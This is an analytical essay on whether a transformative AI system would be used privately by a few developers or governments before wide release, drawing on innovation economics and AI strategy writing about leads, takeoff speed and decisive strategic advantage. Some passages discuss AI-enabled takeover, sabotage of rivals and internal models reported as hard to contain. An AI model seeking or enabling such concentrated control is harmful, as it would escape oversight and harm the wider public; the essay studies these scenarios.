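# Whether a Transformative AI Breakthrough Would Be Exploited by a Few Actors Before It Reached Everyone Else

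## What the question asks

A transformative AI breakthrough is an advance in AI capability large enough to change the economy, science or the balance of power if people used it widely. Suppose only one company or government has such a system. It could sell access to everyone immediately. It could also keep the system to itself and use it to make money, speed up its own research or gain power over others, giving everyone else access later or never. Or somebody might stop the system, so that nobody, including its makers, can use it. The question is how plausible it is that a few holders would exploit such a system before it reached the rest of the world, and whether that is more plausible than nobody using it at all.

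### The terms

In its older and more demanding sense, "transformative AI" means AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Karnofsky (2016) used the term this way in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Readers kept taking it to mean something smaller, so Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. The chart shows a much larger change after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars.

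Defining transformative AI by its effects is awkward here, though. If three hundred people kept an AI system to themselves, it might never cause anything like an industrial revolution, and by Karnofsky's wording it would then never have been transformative. The clause "if people used it widely" is there so that a system held by a few people still counts as transformative if wide use would have that effect.

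A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The nearest legal definition, in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Private use means that the few who hold a capability use it to gain an advantage before rivals and the public have it. General release means that any ordinary customer can get the capability, at which point it has reached the mainstream. Prevention means that nobody uses it, because nobody builds it, somebody destroys it, or a ban holds for everyone.

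### From a finished model to a free download

A model can pass through five stages on its way from one developer's computers to everyone else's. The stages overlap, and many models never reach the last one.

First, the developer finishes training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a simplified account of this process in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A developer builds a large computer, trains a model on it to predict a very large body of data, and then uses other methods, such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), to draw out the model's abilities. The result is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. At this stage only the team that trained the model can do so, and hardly anyone outside the company knows the model exists. Even the team may not know exactly what the model can do. Pachocki stresses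 that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which level of predictive accuracy.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own model in its own work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) limits the term to systems that are available only inside the organisation that built them and already do useful work there. Employees often get more access than any customer would. Developers use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let the model read company code or launch training runs. Outsiders see very little of this because an internal system doesn't generate the user reports, press coverage and tests by rivals that a product on the market does. They have to rely on what the company chooses to disclose.

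Companies do sometimes disclose a good deal. In November 2026 OpenAI published its internal record of how well its models predict text. The Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* that laboratories usually guard this kind of data as trade secrets. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for publishing it even though doing so seriously harmed its own interests, and that harm is presumably why such disclosures are rare.

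Regulators know only slightly more than the public. California's SB 53 treats a model as deployed only once a third party is given it to use, and the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report until then. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still unclear whether the European Union's AI Act covers purely internal use. Kwon and Casper think its wording on systems put into service for a company's "own use" suggests that it does.

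*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internal deployment more widely, to include any model that does privileged work inside the developer, such as AI research or making training data, even if customers can buy the same model. That definition makes sense for safety oversight, but exclusive use matters more for exploitation, because a tool that rivals can also buy gives little head start unless the developer keeps a stronger version for itself. Private use can begin before a model is finished. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was in wide internal use "during the later stages of its development".

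Restricted access means releasing a model to selected companies, agencies or experts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual, gated and hosted release among a developer's options. Usually the model's existence is public knowledge but only the selected few can use it, as with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though a developer could also supply a government in secret. One model can be at two stages at once. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup drawn from vendors' pages, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as on sale to any customer. It lists Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, as available only to organisations that Anthropic has verified and, through a security product, to some business customers.

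At general release, ordinary customers send requests over the internet, and the weights usually stay with the developer. Everyone knows that the model exists, and rivals can start to copy it by distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers commonly do this to their own models to make cheaper versions, and competitors do it too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It reported that when Anthropic released a new model during this activity, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The attribution is Anthropic's own, and the company used it to argue for export controls on chips, so the scale deserves some caution. Distillation requires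 answers from the stronger model, so outsiders can't use it to copy a model that only the developer's staff can reach.

A developer might keep a model private and sell a weaker version of it. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), one researcher said that companies would train a large base model, never release it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Customers would then see a general release without getting the capability that matters.

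The last stage begins when someone publishes an open-weight model of equal ability, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Nobody can recall the model afterwards, and the first holder no longer has exclusive use of that capability over anyone who can afford the hardware. The first holder seldom controls when this happens, because another developer can release such a model. All eight models in TecAdmin's November list, including one from the Chinese company Alibaba, are closed.

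### Four outcomes

On 1 March 2028, a hypothetical company called Halden finishes training a model that can do the work of the company's best research engineers at a hundredth of the cost.

The first holder may use the capability privately before diffusion, its spread to everyone else. Halden starts using the model on 1 April 2028 and tells nobody. Over the next year, Halden uses it to design two better models and patents several battery chemistries. It begins sales in April 2029, a rival has an equally capable model in June 2029, and an equally capable open-weight model appears in 2030. The lead time, from when the first holder starts using the model until a rival has an equally capable one, is fourteen months.

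Private use may also never end. In this case, Halden starts on the same day but uses its gains to buy up the chips that rivals need and to win the only government licence, and in 2045 nobody else has what it had in 2028. The extreme form is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. If Halden instead releases every model one year late for decades, the public is always behind but eventually gets each capability, so this is repeated delayed diffusion rather than permanent private use.

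Under near-immediate general release, Halden tests the model for six weeks, during which only its staff can use it, and starts selling it on 15 April 2028. "Near-immediate" has no exact cutoff, and how much advantage six weeks of exclusive access gives depends on the system. The advantage is very small for a somewhat better coding assistant, but perhaps large for a system that does a year of research in a month.

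In an example of prevention, every government able to host such a training run agrees to a limit in January 2028. Inspectors halt Halden's run in February, Halden deletes the partial weights, and by 2045 nobody has trained an equally capable model. If one defence ministry secretly keeps a copy and finishes the training, the outcome is private use by a different holder. If the agreement lapses in 2031, the breakthrough was only delayed, and one of the other three outcomes follows.

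### Having, withholding and exploiting

Press coverage can make withholding a model look like preventing one. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, cites more than two dozen unnamed people on models inside both companies that are far more powerful than anything on sale. Some people in the debate want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. Under the first proposal, a company's staff would still have the models. Only the second could prevent them, and only if everyone else stopped training too. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Staff can also still use an internal model. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem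 more than 150 years old. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the communities around the proof-checking software Lean say they have formally verified the proof. Exame also notes that neither company has announced an internal-only policy or a general halt.

A holder can have a capability early without exploiting it. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and testing before releasing GPT-4. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, describes months of internal testing as normal for the main commercial models. It proposes using that time as an "adaptation buffer" in which cybersecurity firms find and patch weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. A holder that uses the time only in these ways takes no private advantage from it. A workable test for exploitation is whether the holder gained something it would not have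 gained if everyone else had got the same system on the same day. That test covers Halden's battery patents but not a safety check.

### What each outcome requires

For private use, the holder must first be able to use the capability. This requires computers to run the model, a use that brings some gain, and enough control to make the model do what the holder wants. The holder may lack that control, since Mills's sources describe the newest internal models as difficult or impossible to contain in tests. A company that is afraid to run a model gets no advantage from it.

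The lead must also last longer than it takes to turn the capability into an advantage. Theft, carelessness and rivals' own research all shorten the lead. For example, according to AI Frontiers, a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of Elon Musk's company xAI in July 2025.

The holder must also gain more by not sharing than by selling. The interviews by Field and colleagues contain arguments on both sides, all about models good enough to speed up AI research. In 12 of 25 transcripts, they found the argument that selling such a model would help competitors. In 10, they found the argument that computers are scarce and those serving customers are not doing research; one participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' pay. An argument for selling, also found in 10 transcripts, is that companies funded by investors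 must show growing revenue and so cannot hold a product back. These counts show which reasons researchers thought of, but they are weak evidence about which will prevail.

Prevention is hard because it requires every actor capable of building the system to stop for as long as building it remains possible. In a hypothetical case where each of five developers has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, independently of the others, the chance that all five do so is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. With ten developers it is about 35 per cent. Real decisions are not independent, because one law or treaty can bind many developers at once, so prevention would more likely come through governments than through separate refusals. Pachocki has proposed a common limit on development, which laboratories would cross only after meeting a safety milestone. The Hindustan Times asks whether rivals and open-weight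 developers would accept it. Even if they all did, the limit would only delay development, because it lifts once the milestone is met.

A factor that makes prevention less likely can also make private use less likely. With more capable developers, stopping them all is harder and each can expect a shorter lead, so early general release becomes more likely. Private use could therefore be much more plausible than prevention and still not be the most likely outcome.

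### What the evidence can show

Economic and strategic theory can explain when a holder does better by keeping a capability than by selling it, but it cannot predict the size of the gains and losses for a system that nobody has built. Historical cases show that people have exploited discoveries in secret and have sometimes stopped technologies, but these cases are a biased sample because they leave out secrets that were never uncovered. AI models are also far easier to copy than most earlier discoveries and technologies. The conduct of AI developers and governments up to late 2026 is the closest evidence, but it concerns weaker systems than the one in question, and outsiders know about it mostly from company statements and unnamed employees.

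Most measurements of the gap between developers compare released models. They would date Halden's capability from April 2029, when it began selling the model. A rival that released an equally capable model in June 2029 would appear to be two months behind, although Halden would have been using its own for fourteen months by then.

Researchers' expectations draw on inside knowledge that isn't in any chart, but the samples are small and partly self-selected. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, some of whom they had approached because they had published on self-improving AI. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, more than a year before Mills's sources described the models that now worry them.

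## When using a discovery pays better than selling it

A developer whose model is better than anyone else's can sell access to it or keep it for its own use. Economists studied this choice long before such models existed, by asking how inventors earn money from knowledge that others could copy. Their theory identifies which facts about the invention, its owner and the owner's rivals make secret use more profitable than sale.

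### Profit without customers

In 1794 Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds. He and his partners planned to do all the ginning themselves, and they spent years trying, mostly without success, to stop people copying the machine. But Whitney was also the first to know that cotton production could grow enormously. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, pointed out that he could have profited from this knowledge by buying land suited to cotton, or sites along the routes it would travel, and waiting for prices to rise.

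Hirshleifer shows the size of this kind of gain with an imaginary economy in which each person has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if the harvest is good or 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim on one unit in a good year costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim on one unit in a bad year costs 0.5, so each person's total wealth is 100 + (0.3 × 200) + (0.5 × 80) = 200. Now one person learns privately that the harvest will be good. She buys about 667 good-year claims with all her wealth, then tells everyone what she knows. The price of a good-year claim rises to 0.5, so her claims are worth about 333. She is two-thirds richer although nobody has grown any more corn, so her gain comes entirely at other people's expense. If everyone had heard the news at once, prices would have moved before anyone could trade, and nobody would have gained.

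A real invention also makes production cheaper, which benefits society. But Hirshleifer stresses that this benefit needn't be similar in size to the price changes the invention causes. A minor improvement in locomotives might lead planners to reroute a railway line, which would drastically change land values along the old and new routes.

A developer with an unreleased model that could do most accounting work could trade on what the model implies for the shares of accounting firms and the price of computer chips. It would profit only when prices moved, so after trading it would want the news to come out. This gives it a reason to keep the model secret for a short time and then announce it. A model that is good at predicting prices is different, because its holder can keep making new predictions for as long as rivals lack an equally good model.

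Both kinds of trading have limits. The speculator can bet only as much as it owns or can borrow, and it will struggle to sell a tip to richer people, since anyone can claim to have one. Other events also affect prices, so Whitney couldn't be sure that cotton would get cheaper. Hirshleifer's trader is too small to move the market by buying, but a company betting tens of billions of dollars would push prices against itself and might give its secret away.

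### What a sale gives away

Knowledge is hard to sell, as Arrow (1962) explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. A buyer who does pay can reproduce the information at almost no cost and compete with the seller. Arrow concluded that, without legal protection, the original owner can keep an effective monopoly only by using the information rather than selling it.

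A frontier developer can avoid much of this problem because it sells the model's answers and keeps the weights. Customers can try the model cheaply and judge its worth without getting a copy they could run. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* describes a similar, older business in which companies that license petrochemical processes also supply the catalysts those processes need. A customer who analyses the catalyst still can't work out how to make it, and one who breaks the contract may lose the supply and have to close the plant.

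The comparison fails in one respect. A rival that buys access to a model can use its answers to help train a similar one (distillation), whereas buying a catalyst doesn't show the buyer how to make one. Selling access therefore gives away part of the capability, though more slowly than selling a blueprint would. How much it gives away depends on how good the copies are and how quickly the developer spots and blocks the accounts used to make them.

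Using a discovery privately also risks revealing it. Arrow noted that any productive use of information reveals at least part of it, and that employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. A company that announced a new drug every month would invite questions about how it found them. Using a model to do AI research probably reveals less, since the product is another model that the company can also keep secret. *Secrecy and Patents*, a study of American trade-secret law, notes that the law gives no protection against accidental disclosure, independent discovery or reverse engineering, so the first holder would have no trade-secret claim against a rival that reached the same capability through its own research.

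### Why larger inventions stay secret

*Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) presents a mathematical model in which, when patents are weak, inventors are least inclined to patent their best inventions. In the model, two firms make the same product. One has found a cheaper way to make it, and only that firm knows how much cheaper. It decides whether to patent the method and how much of it to disclose. The other firm can use whatever is disclosed, but if there is a patent, it risks having to pay damages. Both firms then choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises.

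The inventor has a reason to disclose something even without a patent, because the rival will produce less if it believes the inventor's costs are very low. But to prove this convincingly, the inventor has to reveal part of the method, which lowers the rival's costs too. Anton and Yao suggest that the Ford Motor Company may have had this motive when it let journalists write in detail about its unpatented moving assembly line between 1913 and 1915. The articles filled a 440-page book but still left out some of what a competitor would have needed.

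To illustrate with their formulas, suppose the old method costs $50 a unit, nobody would buy the product at $100, and a firm that copies a patented method expects to pay 10 per cent of its sales in damages.

- If the new method costs more than about $45 a unit, the inventor patents it and discloses everything. Copying would save the rival too little to be worth the legal risk.
- If it costs between about $27 and $45, the inventor patents it but discloses only part. The rival copies that part and pays damages, much as if it had bought a licence.
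- If it costs less than about $27, the inventor doesn't patent it and relies mainly on secrecy.

The inventor earns money from its own sales and from damages the rival pays. A larger invention lowers the market price and, with it, the damages, but raises the inventor's profit per unit. At about $27, these effects make it worth giving up the patent. With a patent, the inventor would have to disclose enough to bring the rival's cost down to about $37. Giving up the damages is itself a sign of strength, so without a patent the inventor can disclose less and leave the rival's cost at about $45.

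In the model, this happens only if legal protection is weak enough that expected damages are less than a third of the copier's sales. But weak protection seems to be common. Anton and Yao cite an earlier sample of 48 innovations, in which rivals had imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented ones within four years. *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) reports that firms patent only a fraction of their inventions and typically consider secrecy more effective. These findings fit the theory, but they don't show directly that firms keep their largest inventions the most secret.

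To apply the theory to AI, one can replace the patent with general release under terms that forbid distillation. The expected damages are probably small when the copier is in another country, as in Anthropic's complaint against three Chinese laboratories. Under the theory, a developer would then release small improvements and keep large ones secret. It could still publish some of the secret model's results, such as a mathematical proof or the design of a new material. Rivals and investors would learn something about the developer's position from these results without getting the model itself.

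An inventor can also license one version of a technology and keep another. Anton and Yao mention that chemical companies often license an early version of a process and reserve a later one for themselves, as BASF did with its process for making phthalic anhydride, an industrial chemical. An AI developer that sells a weaker model and keeps its best one does much the same.

I'd be cautious about carrying the result over to AI in full, were it not for one repair that the theory allows.

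In Anton and Yao's main model, the rival does no research of its own, whereas every frontier developer does. They argue that an inventor whose rival also invents would still keep some of its knowledge secret, but they leave the full analysis to later work. Even if they are right, a secret is worth less when a rival will soon discover the same thing.

### What the holder can't do alone

Arrow qualified his point about private use by noting that the owner of information may not be able to exploit it as well as others could. Teece (1986) built his theory around this in *Profiting from technological innovation*. An invention usually needs what Teece calls complementary assets, such as factories, a sales force and after-sales support, before it earns money. When imitation is easy, the owners of these assets may get the profit instead of the inventor.

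His best-known example is the CAT scanner, developed by EMI, a British company that also made records and films. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973. It lost its market lead within six years, and by the eighth year it had left the business to companies that had entered later. Inventors do better when their technology is hard to copy, because they have time to build or buy the assets they lack. Secrecy could give an AI developer time to do the same.

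How much a developer must share therefore depends on how it uses the model. If the model designs a better battery, the developer needs a factory or a partner that has one, and the partner will want a share of the profit and will learn something about where the design came from. A new medicine needs clinical trials and a way to reach doctors. Private use is easiest in financial trading, software and AI research. Trading and software need much less from outsiders. AI research mostly needs computers and skilled staff, which a frontier developer already has, although it may rent the computers from a cloud company that can raise its prices.

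Computing power also makes AI unlike the inventions that Arrow had in mind. Once somebody has thought of the cotton gin, a second person can use the idea without taking it away from the first, but a model needs computing power every time it runs. If chips are scarce, a developer that serves more customers has fewer left for its own research. It does best to shift computing power to research as long as an extra hour of computing is worth more there than customers would pay for it. Because the developer will run the most promising experiments first, the value of each extra hour will probably fall as research expands, and the developer will end up splitting its computing power between research and customers.

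Investors push developers towards selling. Better research doesn't immediately bring in money to pay the electricity bill, while revenue from customers can also buy chips for the next model. Arrow's problem with buyers also applies to investors, who can't value a secret model without learning something about it. Anton and Yao warn that what an inventor tells its financial backers may reach competitors. A developer with large savings or a rich parent company can keep a model secret for longer than one that must raise money every year.

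A company that already sells a good model may be slower to release a better one. Arrow showed that a monopolist whose invention raises its profits from P to P′ gains only P′ − P, while an outsider with a large enough invention could gain all of P′. The same reasoning applies to releasing a model, since the new one takes customers from the old. This reason for delay disappears once a rival's product is about to take those customers anyway.

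### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer could gain $2 billion a month by using a new model in secret, or $3 billion a month by selling access to it. If the developer keeps the model secret, rivals need eight months to build an equal one through their own research. If it sells access, they copy the model within four months. For simplicity, the developer's gains end as soon as a rival has an equal model.

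Using the discovery secretly earns $2 billion a month for eight months, or $16 billion. Selling it immediately earns $3 billion a month for four months, or $12 billion, so secrecy pays better even though it earns less each month. If rivals can catch up in five months despite the secrecy, secret use earns only $10 billion, and selling pays better. The two choices earn the same if rivals need six months.

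But the developer can also use the model first and sell it later. If rivals need eight months to catch up, it can use the model for four months and then sell it for the remaining four.

| Plan | Rivals need 8 months | Rivals need 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Use in secret throughout | $16 billion | $10 billion |
| Sell immediately | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Use in secret, then sell for the last 4 months | $20 billion | $14 billion |

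The best plan in both cases is to use the discovery privately first and sell it later. The private use lasts four months in the first case and one month in the second. Selling a weaker model during the wait could add to the total, provided it didn't take too much computing power.

This plan works only if the developer knows when its rivals will catch up, and it won't. Suppose that in any month a rival might release an equal model and wipe out the $12 billion of future sales. Waiting one more month gains $2 billion, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of such a release that month is below 2/12, or about 17 per cent. A developer that thinks a rival is close behind should sell early, even if it would gain a lot from a long secret lead.

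### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that selling will be far more valuable than this example assumes. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published their argument as *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They accept that a technology able to automate all research and development, and used for nothing else, could add at least a few percentage points to yearly economic growth, but they deny that this would be its most valuable use.

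Their first argument is that research contributes less to growth than people think. Output per worker in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Drawing on official estimates, they attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private research, and about 0.4, roughly a fifth of the total, to private and public research combined. About half of the growth came from workers having more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in research. They say that anyone who wants to create economic value should automate the work that people currently pay most for.

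Most of the benefit of research also goes to competitors, customers and later inventors, not to the company that does it. So even when research is valuable to society, a developer may earn more by using its computers for ordinary work.

Erdil and Barnett then consider AI systems that improve AI. Better systems could find better algorithms, which would let more AI researchers run on the same chips and find still better algorithms. If research needed only thinking, they would consider a self-sustaining acceleration about as likely as not. But they expect it to also need experiments, which take computing power. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If the value for AI research were similar, they say, the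 acceleration would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. They admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research.

Their last argument is about the order in which jobs become automatable. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. The others involved work such as handling samples, operating equipment and directing long studies. An AI system that could do all of this could also do many ordinary jobs, so they expect widespread automation to come before the full automation of research. The public would have seen large disruptions by then, so a breakthrough would not come without warning.

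Erdil has a commercial interest in this view. He later co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, according to the description of the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. But most of the argument rests on figures that anyone can check. It also doesn't depend on AI staying weak. In a discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* on the forum LessWrong, one of the two authors wrote that he expects AI to eventually equal or surpass people in virtually every domain, and that this alone doesn't refute the thesis.

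### What the disagreement depends on

If most of the money is in broad automation, a developer will struggle to earn it alone. The work is spread over thousands of industries, each with its own premises, customers and licences, so under Teece's theory the developer would do better to sell access to the firms that already have them. Suppose that sales in the worked example bring in $10 billion a month instead of $3 billion. Four months of sales are then worth $40 billion, and waiting another month to gain $2 billion makes sense only if the chance of a rival's release is below 5 per cent.

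However, the growth figures measure the value of research to the whole economy, while a developer cares about its own gain. Hirshleifer's trader got rich from knowledge that was worth nothing to society. A developer that used its model to overtake its competitors might likewise take most of their business while adding little to national output. Companies also fail to capture the benefits of research partly because others learn from it, and secrecy limits how much others can learn.

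Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about where most of the value lies in the economy as a whole, a few people could still use the strongest system privately first. A developer could devote 95 per cent of its computing power to customers and run its best model for itself on the other 5 per cent.

The argument about the order of automation is weaker for AI research than for medicine, because AI researchers do most of their work on computers. They also need to manage long projects and coordinate with colleagues, so reasoning alone may not be enough. But a system could learn to do these things on a computer without learning to work in a laboratory or a shop.

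The argument about computing power matters more. If AI research soon runs short of computing power for experiments, a secret model gives its developer only a limited boost, rivals with enough chips can catch up, and revenue becomes more useful because it buys chips. If the developer can instead make a lot of progress with the chips it already has, each month of private use may produce a better model before rivals match the old one. The developer could then sell each model shortly before competitors caught up with it and keep the next one for itself. In that case, the gain from secrecy would no longer end after eight months.

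## How long a lead must last and what it could buy

A developer that wants only profit can use a lead of a few months and then start selling, but an actor that wants lasting power has to get so far ahead that nobody can catch up or stop it. Whether a few months could be enough for that depends on how fast AI improves in that time.

### The lead and the speed of the transition

Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a project gets a decisive strategic advantage, the power to dominate all others, if it is far enough ahead of the next project in capability. This summary of his argument comes from Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading guide to the book's fifth chapter.

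Bostrom calls the change from roughly human-level AI to AI far above human level a takeoff. In earlier technology races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead of its nearest follower. If a takeoff lasts only days, a project with that lead will finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

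Suppose a takeoff lasts one year and the leading project starts six months before the second. The leader could dominate its rival even though their takeoffs overlap. Bostrom expects progress to accelerate after the "crossover", the point when the AI system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. If the leader reaches the crossover after nine months and finishes three months later, its rival will still be three months short of the crossover. The leader could use those months to disable the rival's project.

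An actor with such an advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't try to rule the world with them. Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI in a similar position would be more likely than a group of people to take control, partly because people are reluctant to risk what they already have.

### How four months becomes a factor of 16

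Suppose we measure capability by a single number, such as how much research a system can do in a day on a fixed set of chips, and this number doubles every four months. A developer four months ahead is then twice as capable as its rival. In general, a lead of L months with a doubling time of D months makes the leader 2^(L/D) times as capable.

Now suppose that AI systems can take over AI research once they reach a certain level, and that capability then doubles every month. When the leader reaches this level, its rival is at half of it and still improving at the old pace, so the rival needs another four months to get there. By then the leader has doubled its capability four times and is 16 times as capable as the rival. The rival then speeds up too, so the ratio stays at 16 and the lead in time is still four months.

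This result assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader and that the fast doubling continues. The table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's if one of these assumptions fails. In the third column, the rival steals the leader's method after two months and immediately starts doubling every month. In the fourth, each developer gets only two fast doublings before a shortage of computing power for experiments slows it to the old pace.

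| Months after the leader reaches the level | Fast doubling continues | Rival steals the method after 2 months | Each gets two fast doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 16 | 5.7 | 2 |

The last column shows what would happen if Erdil and Barnett were right that AI research soon runs short of computing power. The leader's advantage rises to 5.7, stays there for two months and then falls back to where it began. The leader would gain lasting power only by doing something within a few months that its rivals couldn't later undo, such as winning an exclusive licence or taking over a government.

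### Whether a slower transition would be enough

Many people rejected Bostrom's picture because sudden jumps in technology are rare. Kokotajlo (2019) replied that a lead could be decisive even without a jump. He granted that AI might change the world as the industrial revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

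He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. He asked readers to imagine the Germany of 1939 facing the world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years, and leads of that length are fairly common among technology projects. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people would still be doing much of the spying. Rich parent companies and investors would fund the project while it kept its discoveries to itself.

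Readers objected to the historical comparison because the Germany of 1939 depended on imported fuel and on foreign factories that didn't exist in 1910, so its tanks might soon have run out of petrol. Germany was also a large country, while an AI project might account for one part in 100,000 of the world economy. Such a project would have to double in size about 17 times to match everyone else. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés had landed in Mexico with a tiny fraction of the region's people and wealth and ruled it within three years. Commenters on Grace's guide had already pointed out that disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success.

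In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo identifies what he considers the worst mistake in his earlier argument, which was confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a developer has 100 useful ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 50 a year, the developer is two years ahead. If the rivals start discovering 500 a year, the same 100 ideas put it only about ten weeks ahead. A leader can keep its lead in time only by accelerating as much as everyone else.

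He compares two developers that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches every point three seconds after the first. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the time gap shrinks greatly.

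He concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought a slow transition could give one company a decisive strategic advantage. He thought 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably be enough. So the likelihood of a decisive lead depends heavily on how much of the progress happens inside one organisation. The calculation with the factor of 16 assumes the extreme case, in which each developer's acceleration comes entirely from its own systems.

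In the discussion of the review, a reader asked whether an advantage should depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo agreed that a better model might work that way. In practice the leading actor needs both. A system that does 16 times as much research as a rival's is of little use if the rival will match it next week. Even a two-year lead matters little if the leading system is only slightly better.

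### Why capability does not convert directly into power

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a dissent for Grace's guide that new technologies usually spread through the whole world because they are more useful at a larger scale and their owners do better by selling them. He also argued that a small group with a technological lead will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined unless its lead outweighs its small size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

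That budget dates from 2014. A billion dollars times 10,000 is $10 trillion, which a developer that spends $100 billion a year would reach by becoming 100 times as productive. A sixteenfold gain would take it to $1.6 trillion. Christiano's objection is weaker against today's largest developers than it was against a small laboratory, but it still holds for a lead of this size.

Christiano also mentioned an exception. The value of different resources might change so abruptly that a company's share of the world's resources jumped from 0.01 to 90 per cent. This could happen if AI research became the world's most valuable activity overnight and one company did most of it. He thought this unlikely, because other people would probably see the change coming and buy the same resources.

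Even an AI system that did most of the world's work might not give anyone much power. Grace points out that different people could control different copies. A bank, a hospital and an army would each use its own copies for its own goals, and the company that built the system might have no say in how they did so. The company could keep control by keeping the system private, but then the system wouldn't be doing most of the world's work.

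An actor with a lead in AI also needs machines, land and factories. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates how quickly a leader could build them up. Suppose one company had a monopoly on the best AI, bought $1 trillion of physical capital and had nine months before a rival caught up. The world's productive physical capital, such as factories and equipment, is worth about $400 trillion. To end up with more than everyone else, the company would have to double its capital every month, since $1 trillion × 2^9 is $512 trillion. Forethought estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double after AI matched people at all kinds of work. At that rate, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

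Forethought thinks one company could plausibly succeed but probably wouldn't. In a note added later, it considers this somewhat more plausible, because the company might by then have AI that had already improved itself far beyond human level. The company would also have to defend its monopoly against rivals and the government, which Forethought suggests it might do by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors. Christiano thought a state would be more likely to seize such a company's assets than the company would be to start seizing other people's.

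A country could do this more easily. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and Forethought thinks a lead in AI might raise that above half. If growth then kept speeding up as economies got larger, the country could eventually outgrow all the others combined, even if they traded freely among themselves. But it would have to stop its technology from spreading. Otherwise, American AI companies would compete to sell their systems abroad, for example to German factory owners, who would use them to build better machines in Germany. Forethought thinks a government could prevent this only with a large, well-coordinated effort, which might come from a bloc of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian states or from a small group that had staged a coup.

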